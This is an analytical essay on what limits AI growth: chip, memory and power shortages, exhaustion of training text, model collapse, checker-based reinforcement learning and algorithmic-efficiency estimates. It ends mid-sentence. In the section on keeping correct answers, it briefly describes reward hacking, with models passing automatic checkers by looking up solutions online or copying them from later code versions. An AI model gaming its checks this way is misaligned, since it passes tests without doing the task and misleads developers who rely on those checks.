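Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all AI chips. Its factories became a bottleneck in 2026. TSMC makes the newest AI chips with its 3-nanometre process. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, TSMC used about 70% of its capacity for this process in early 2025 and has used about 100% or more since late that year, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers have already booked its capacity for the next manufacturing generation through 2028.

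AI used only a small share of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2025, but other customers were using most of the rest. AI companies can outbid them, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes logic as a softer constraint than memory or packaging. But TSMC reserves some capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, even though they pay less, in case demand for AI collapses.

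New factories take two to four years to build, so the 2026 shortage partly reflects decisions from 2023 and 2024, when TSMC invested less than it had in 2022. It is now investing far more. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July TSMC raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, well above what analysts expected. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists new factories for 3-nanometre chips that should start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona later that year and in Japan in 2028.

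Chipmakers' output grows more slowly than their investment. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year, while its output of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, grew 8% a year. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that even if spending grew 50% a year, total wafer capacity would grow only about 27% a year. It expected production of the most advanced wafers to grow by 5% to 20% a year.

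TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Chipmakers wait 12 to 18 months for new equipment, most of it from ASML. Installing it and getting the rate of faulty chips down brings the total to about two years, even in an existing factory.

Memory may be a tighter limit than logic. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. For a while, AI companies could get more high-bandwidth memory by diverting production from ordinary computer memory. But each gigabyte uses three to four times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and AI already accounts for most of the demand for the class of memory that includes both.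 According to CNAS, engineers have made little progress over the past decade in fitting more memory into the same area, so making more memory now requires more factories.

Memory companies have reason to be careful. In earlier booms, manufacturers built too much and prices collapsed, and the number of significant producers has fallen from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. These companies cut investment in 2023 and 2024 because they were losing money. The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

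### Electricity

According to CNAS, electricity was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, before chips overtook it. By late 2025, AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to peak electricity demand in New York State.

The chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but that isn't enough to offset the growth in computing power. If computing power increases 2.5-fold each year, electricity demand increases about 1.8-fold and doubles every 14 months. Starting from 25 gigawatts, five years of this would bring AI's demand to about 450 gigawatts, close to the 477 gigawatts that the whole United States generated on average in 2023.

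In 2024 Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a 2030 training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and the United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Connecting plants to the grid is slower. By the same 2024 estimates, a transmission line typically takes about ten years, new plants waited an average of five years for a connection to the American grid, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Building a power plant at the data centre avoids some of these waits, but the developer still has to find a site and a supply of gas.

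Chip and power shortages also affect each other. A company that expects to lack electricity orders fewer chips, so chipmakers build less capacity. There are then too few chips when the electricity becomes available. This may be one reason why the tightest constraint keeps changing.

### How longer waits slow growth

In its September 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for compute at different levels of investment.

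| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
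| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Longer waits slow the growth of compute because investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once. They prefer to pay for one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Epoch AI therefore thought that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend suggested.

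The slowdown hasn't reached the leading developers yet. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2 times a year when Epoch AI made this forecast, and OpenAI's president has since testified that spending would triple in 2026, to $50 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending was quadrupling every year. These companies can avoid some of the wait by renting chips that others have already installed, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI. Renting increases a developer's share of the world's chips but not the total supply, so it only postpones the problem of lead times.

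### Growth after the one-off gains end

Suppose that AI's share of chip production stops rising, developers' shares settle and training runs get no longer. Only the number of advanced chips and the performance of each can then grow. Take 20% a year for chip output, the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for advanced wafers, and 30% for efficiency:

1.20 × 1.30 = 1.56

doubling time = ln 2 / ln 1.56 = 0.693 / 0.445 = 1.56 years

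Computing power would grow 56% a year, doubling about every 19 months instead of the current nine. Over five years it would grow about ninefold, compared with nearly a hundredfold at the current pace. Halving a model's reducible loss requires about 49 times the compute, which would take almost nine years to reach at this rate. The doubling time depends heavily on how fast factories increase chip output. It would be about 27 months if output grew only 5% a year, and about 17 months if it grew 27%.

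This is still exponential growth, at a faster rate than many industries ever reach. But it would lead to a very different future from the one projected by extending the 2020 to 2026 trend.

AI can delay a slowdown in computing growth by taking wafers from other products. If chip output and efficiency together add only 56% a year, AI's share of advanced wafers would have to grow 1.6-fold a year to keep its computing power growing 2.5-fold. Starting from 12% in 2025, that share would pass half in about three years and reach 100% in about four and a half, around 2030. Memory would probably limit growth sooner, because AI already uses most of it.

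### The forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
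| Power from sites across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in communication during training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI estimates that the run would need about 6 gigawatts. It started from the 27 megawatts used by Meta's Llama 3.1 and multiplied by 5,000 for the larger run. It then divided by 24, because it expected chips to be four times as efficient, lower precision to halve the power needed and training to last three times as long. Chip efficiency can keep improving, but lower precision and longer training, which together account for a factor of six, are one-off gains.

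Chip supply is ahead of what the forecast required. A training run of this size needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, the world needs about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, and if that total grows 2.5 times a year, it will pass 100 million in autumn 2027. Data centre construction is also keeping up. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, and if the largest sites keep growing on trend, a single data centre would reach 20 million by the middle of 2029. Developers could also link several sites together. The forecast correctly predicted that power would be the first constraint, but it did not predict that wafers would become a main limit.

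Training runs are harder to track because companies now disclose less. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The run forecast for 2030 would be 400 times larger. Developers would reach that size in early 2029 if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, and in late 2029 if they grow fourfold. They would reach it around the start of 2032 if runs grow only as fast as chip sales, and in 2039 if runs grow 56% a year. The forecast therefore depends on developers continuing to raise their share of the world's compute for most of the decade, which they have room to do.

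In May 2026 Epoch AI was less optimistic about what comes afterwards. It argued that the leading developers will use up their room to grow within a few years and that their growth can't continue unless the economy changes fundamentally. It doesn't expect a sudden stop, because even with flat spending, companies would add chips every year and the chips would improve. The training run forecast for 2030 is compatible with this argument, since the one-off gains could last just long enough to make it possible.

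### Can revenue remove the bottlenecks?

People who expect growth to continue can reply that shortages attract investment. If AI earns enough, its developers can outbid phone makers for wafers, pay for new factories in advance and build their own power plants. Packaging is their best example. It held back AI chip production in 2023, when TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month. Two years later, TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000. Money can also speed up construction. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, while such a project normally takes one to two years.

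Extra spending in 2026 has mostly determined who gets the existing chips. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% this year, according to Epoch AI, and CNAS found that the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity, and TSMC turned them down. Long-term contracts tie up so much of the output that some buyers can't get more chips at any price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold.

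The reply is stronger over five years or more, because there is time to build factories, but the amount of money needed becomes the difficulty. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can't increase their share, fourfold growth would require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year. If each dollar buys about 30% more computing every year, spending would have to roughly triple (4 / 1.3). It is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Tripling it twice would take it to about 9%, and a third time to about 27%. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Revenue can remove the bottlenecks only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, and soon enough for the factories to open in time.

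Chip manufacturers also have to build factories before they know whether that revenue will arrive. If demand for computing power grows 2.5 times a year and a factory takes three years to build, the manufacturer has to plan for demand almost 16 times today's. Chips that improve by 30% a year would be 2.2 times better by then, so output would still have to grow about sevenfold. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that he is "very nervous" about whether the demand is real. If TSMC builds for a sevenfold increase and only a threefold one comes, more than half of its capacity for AI chips will be idle.

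## Training data

A developer with enough chips still needs something to train the model on. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, larger models need more text, and the number of training tokens (D) grows with the square root of compute (C):

D = √(20C / 6)

Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. If all of that compute went to pretraining, the run would need about 820 trillion tokens, which is probably more usable text than the public web holds.

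### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text people have put on the public web. The 2024 revision started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raised the central estimate to 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

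They then corrected for quality and repetition. Much of the text on the web is too low in quality to help a model, and filtering experiments suggested keeping only 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, and they judged that repeated passes could be equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The two corrections nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

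Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, fortyfold growth takes ln 40 / ln 2.4 = 4.2 years, which points to 2028. The full model, which also allows for limits on compute, gives a median year of 2028 for exhausting the stock of text, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on extra text would exhaust it a year or two sooner.

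Outsiders can't check this forecast directly because the leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, but the compute estimate for xAI's Grok 4 allows a rough check. If half of its 5 × 10^26 FLOP went into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 4 used about 29 trillion tokens, or 7% of the stock. Using the whole stock at the same ratio would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 200 times Grok 4's pretraining compute. If pretraining compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a developer would reach that level between late 2028 and mid-2029, so the forecast still looks about right.

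A shortage of good text can slow AI progress before the text runs out. According to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, and progress in 2025 would probably have been faster with more good text. OpenAI's pretraining loss still fell steeply in 2026, so the shortage hasn't stopped progress in pretraining. But OpenAI measured that loss on code, which is unusually plentiful.

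### Other sources of data

Finding more text delays its exhaustion only slightly when demand grows exponentially. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock postpones exhaustion by ln 2 / ln 2.4 = 0.79 years, or less than ten months. Increasing the stock tenfold would postpone it by 2.6 years.

Training on the same text repeatedly can't add much, since the estimate of 400 trillion tokens already includes repeated passes. Based on the experiments used for that adjustment, the theoretical limit of repetition is about 15 times the original text, but reaching it would take so many passes that most of the compute would be wasted.

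Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Even if a model learned as much from all of this as from text, it would only multiply the raw stock by about four and last about 20 months. Scientific data is far more abundant. The text of the whole indexed web takes up about 2,000 terabytes, while one forecast predicted that genomics would produce at least 2 million terabytes of new data a year by 2025. Nobody knows how much a language model would gain from training on it.

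Private text is the largest reserve of ordinary language. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a thousand trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues think using them would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Training on people's messages would be a grave breach of privacy, and the text is of lower quality and split between rival companies. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

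Spending money helps more when a developer needs particular data than when it needs a lot of data. Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning the range of skills it shows. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for training. A few thousand of these would add little to the total number of tokens, but they show steps that the finished spreadsheets on the web leave out.

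### Text that models write

Models themselves can write almost any amount of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But training on the output of earlier models may make new models worse, a problem called model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Ilia Shumailov and others in which repeated rounds of such training made the output increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

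When each model learns only from the previous model's writing, facts can disappear. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages that a model writes, and the next model learns from 1,000 of those passages. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1,000, or 37%, and if the fact is lost, no later model can recover it. A fact that appears in one passage in 100 has only a 0.004% chance of disappearing in the same round. Rare knowledge is therefore lost first, and each model's writing is slightly more ordinary than the previous model's.

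Keeping the original human text in the training mixture prevents model collapse, because facts that model-written text omits are still there to learn. Several later experiments found that such mixtures, or more varied data, reduce the damage. Forethought notes that purely model-written data still often does worse than a mixture that retains some human text. Model collapse is therefore a danger of carelessly training on model output without human text, and developers can avoid it. But to improve on an earlier model, the data also needs information which that model lacked, and a reliable check on the model's answers can supply it.

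### Keeping the correct answers

If a model attempts each of 10,000 mathematics problems 64 times, with a 3% chance of success on each attempt, it will solve about 86% of the problems at least once (1 − 0.97^64) and produce about 19,000 correct solutions in all. A program checks the attempts against the known answers and discards the other 621,000.

The next model trains on the solutions that remain, so it learns to reliably solve problems that its predecessor solved only occasionally. It then solves some problems that its predecessor never could, and those solutions go into the next round. Reinforcement learning relies on the same checks. In *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain report that people in the industry told them a task needs a success rate of at least 2% or 3% to be useful, and that developers might drop it at around 70%. The model learns by comparing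 successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

This loop can make a model more capable than the people whose text it learned from. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, with the winner determined by the rules. Computer-checked proofs suit this kind of training just as well, since the checker rarely accepts a wrong proof.

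Most checks are less reliable, and their errors matter most on hard problems. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct and f the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts. If it accepts every correct attempt, the share of wrong solutions in the next model's training data is:

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Wrong attempts that the checker accepts | Errors in the training data if the model succeeds 30% of the time | Errors if it succeeds 3% of the time |
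|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 24% |
| 5% | 10% | 62% |
| 20% | 32% | 87% |

A checker that wrongly passes one bad attempt in twenty is tolerable on moderately hard problems, but on very hard ones, where few attempts are correct, most of the attempts it passes are wrong. Training also increases the rate of wrong passes over time, because it rewards any attempt that passes the checker. For example, a model might look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the code it is supposed to fix.

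Even in programming, passing an automatic test doesn't guarantee good work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the submissions accepted by the automatic grader for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software tasks. Business plans and research proposals have no test suite. To grade them, a developer can ask experts, which is slow and expensive, or use another AI model, in which case nobody knows what function the training optimizes.

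### Building places to practise

Developers have responded by buying more tasks that a computer can check. These tasks take place in reinforcement learning environments, which are settings where a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader. For example, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and the grader would compare the model's choice with the right one.

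Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs about $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy between half a million and five million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, so developers could afford many more tasks and environments.

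The supply of practice tasks can grow with spending, unlike the stock of human text. The suppliers' main difficulty is quality. They can find experts, but they struggle to manage them, to stop them from using AI to write the tasks, and to make graders that models can't fool. Poor tasks are costly because a developer spends an estimated $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on.

### Work that gives slow feedback

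Much paid work has no clear specification and takes months to show results, and people learn it on the job. In an interview quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was 90% sure that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

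The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that checkable practice tasks will be enough. In a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his show. They were mediocre at jobs such as tidying transcripts, and they never improved. His human editors had improved by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. Patel calls this ability, which the models lacked, continual learning. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

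In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job, the industry doesn't need to pay for environments that teach them skills such as using spreadsheets in advance, and that if they won't, they can't replace most workers soon. He concedes that teaching common tools once is efficient. But a biologist who identifies cells on slides is valuable partly because nobody has to build a training programme for the way her laboratory prepares its slides. Patel expects human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

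Greenblatt, replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, agreed that learning on the job matters but saw no difference in kind between how people do it and reinforcement learning. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. AI companies were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

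Part of the progress since then has come from a workaround: a model can keep notes on earlier sessions and read them before it starts a new one. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using long texts. It is still more like reading notes on how to play the saxophone than practicing it. In September 2026, Forethought still counted learning from few examples and applying the lesson elsewhere among AI's main weaknesses.

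### Does the missing data exist?

Reed goes further than Patel and argues that better learning methods won't help where there are no examples to learn from, even if they cut the number of examples a model needs by a factor of a thousand. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. For most other jobs, the web has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work.

Reed argues that simulation doesn't solve this because AI researchers inside a data centre couldn't tell whether success in the simulation meant success outside. Some of the necessary information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people act. An isolated AI would therefore get better at its own tests without getting better at the work. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He concludes that AI will have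 to acquire most skills slowly, through use in the real economy.

Forethought answered the same objection four months later by distinguishing a trained model from the method used to train it. A model trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first used to process text and also works for images, sound and robots. AI that automates AI research could therefore develop a training method that needs as few examples as a person does, test it on very different digital tasks, and then apply it to ordinary jobs.

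On this view, developers could quickly collect real examples of people's work. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in every job. Companies might refuse to share the knowledge that sets them apart, but a developer could train a separate model for each company and keep its data away from competitors. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion in AI research, and expects data shortages to at most double the length of that explosion.

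Forethought has the better argument about learning methods, which tend to transfer. Its argument from 300 years of experience is less convincing, because that experience consists of four-month stretches. The footage would include thousands of sales calls but wouldn't show whether a factory opened during filming was a good investment five years later, and filming more people wouldn't reveal that any sooner. Reed's objection is therefore strongest for strategy, management and much of science, and weak for office work where each case ends within weeks.

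The two papers also disagree less about the near future than their titles suggest. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, since the web has plenty of code but few records of good judgement about which experiments to run. The length of the delay depends on whether skills learned on tasks with checkable answers carry over to other tasks.

### How far skills carry over

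Evidence from 2026 suggests that gains from reinforcement learning transfer only partly to other kinds of tasks. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and also trained models on one subject at a time and tested them on others. The gains were large on tasks similar to the training but inconsistent on others, and they could disappear on tasks that required a different pattern of reasoning.

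Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of a small model with 4 billion parameters, using the same training method and 5,000 prompts for each copy. One copy was trained on mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its replies. In the conversation tests, another AI model judged the replies.

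| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training the model on mathematics improved its AlpacaEval score 45% as much as training it on conversation did, and its Arena-Hard score 71% as much. More checkable data didn't close the gap. Another model of the same size, which its developers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training on conversation, however, brought nearly all the gains in mathematics and programming.

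This counts against the claim that training on checkable tasks improves a model only at those tasks, and also against the hope that it improves the model at everything. It suggests that developers should reward open-ended work directly. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the ways to do this, for long answers such as proofs. But a reward model needs many human judgements, and although people can compare two chat replies in a minute, comparing two research programmes might take them years. Larger models may also transfer skills differently from one with 4 billion parameters. The best models still fall short on varied professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

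Some tasks may look impossible to check only because models are still bad at them. For *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper, and graded each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a grader would have had nothing to reward, but later ones could be ranked using the same list. The researcher suspects that AI's research ideas are improving in the same hidden way. That is possible, but the list of requirements was based on a published answer, and no one can write such a list in advance for an idea that nobody has tried.

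## Better algorithms

A developer who can't get more chips or text can still improve a model by using both more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a developer needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a given pretraining loss last year and needs 3 × 10^24 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The name is slightly misleading, because most estimates also include gains from better training data, which outsiders can't separate from gains in the algorithms.

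### Twelve times a year

Forecasters combine chips and algorithms in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the usual calculation. Developers use about four times as much compute for training each year, and better algorithms make each unit about three times as effective, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year, doubling every 3.3 months. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 250,000-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold for physical compute alone. A model's reducible loss would halve in 1.6 years instead of 2.8.

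The sum assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, so a method that triples the value of a small training run also triples the value of a huge one. It also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute stopped growing. Recent research casts doubt on both assumptions, and the factor of three is also uncertain.

### Where the factor of three comes from

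The best-known early estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on predicting Wikipedia articles or an older standard collection of text. They then adapted the scaling law for loss by letting the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text grow exponentially with time:

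N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y0))

Y is the year a model came out, Y0 is a reference year, and g and h are the rates of progress. A billion-parameter model from 2020 might therefore perform like a larger model from 2016. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every two years and effective text every year, effective compute would double every eight months.

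Ho and colleagues found that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. From 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it did more than algorithms to improve the models. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 literally, since no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000.

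A simpler method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used this method with scores on a broad index of benchmarks. These lines often rest on a handful of models, and one or two unusual ones can greatly change their slope. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions a line that implied a 30,000-fold gain per year.

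| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times |
| Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 | Algorithms in general | About 4 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including reinforcement learning | About 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Reaching a score that another model has already reached | About 60 times |

The four figures in the table measure different things. Catching up is easier than leading, because a developer can train a new model on the output of an existing one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated and took 3% as much compute to train.

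Ho and colleagues' statistical method treats all models from the same year as equally advanced, although some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. Parker Whitfill has argued that if the laboratories with better methods also use more compute, the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower. However, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after about the same amount of training compute, which suggests a two- to fivefold gain each year. A factor of three is a reasonable middle figure for pretraining, but the twelvefold estimate could be off by more than a factor of two.

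### A few changes that matter most at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers with the standard improvements of recent years, removed the improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so all the tested changes together, including the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

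The transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. It had replaced the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute increased. To match a weak transformer, an LSTM needed about 8 times the compute, and to match a better one it needed 29 times. They extended the two curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and split the total gain since the LSTM into three parts:

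352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the two largest changes together account for 88%. Chinchilla's ratio also matters more for larger models, since the older rule worked well for small models but wasted more and more compute as models grew.

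These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion applies to. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. Nobody spent years learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Data, which the experiments didn't test, probably accounts for some of that difference.

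Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Their training data differs more, because developers used to train on barely edited web pages and now use filtered text, much of it written by models for the purpose. The comparison of public data sets that Gundlach and colleagues cite shows a smaller effect, with most of the older sets within a factor of three of each other. But it covers filtered web text, and the private data on which companies now spend billions may have helped far more.

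### If the gains only come with more compute

When a design's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older design it is compared with. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with about four times more compute, its algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues. This happens without any new invention, so there is no gain relative to the previous year's transformer.

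This is a problem for the figure of twelve, because the Chinchilla formula describes transformers and so already includes everything a transformer gains from scale. Multiplying compute by an efficiency gain measured against LSTMs, and then using the Chinchilla formula to predict the loss, counts part of the improvement twice. The estimate that the reducible loss halves in 1.6 years is therefore too optimistic to the extent that the factor of three comes from comparisons with LSTMs.

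It also means that better algorithms can't be relied on to make up for a shortage of chips. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens by 63% a year while compute grows fourfold, it widens about 2.2 times with each tenfold increase in compute. Growth in compute might settle at 56% a year once AI can't take a larger share of the world's chips. The lead would then widen by only 17% a year, and measured algorithmic progress would slow sharply even if researchers were as inventive as before.

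Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the logic but thinks the effect is small for the comparisons that companies make. He guesses that they compare each new model with the previous generation's scaling curve rather than with an LSTM. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, which is 3.3 times as much. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

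Davidson is right that comparing models a year apart removes most of the distortion, since compute grows only a few times in a year. Only the companies have the training curves that would show whether the remaining gain is closer to 2.5 or to 1.1. Epoch AI notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. This is some indirect evidence for Davidson's view, since it would be hard to explain if every gain depended on scale.

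### Thirteen times cheaper

Prices show efficiency more directly, because companies publish them. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest in mathematics, 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest in games, 7- to 10-fold.

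Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. That works out to more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. They found that costs fall about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. An earlier Epoch AI study, *AI inference price trends*, found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

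The price of an answer is roughly a product:

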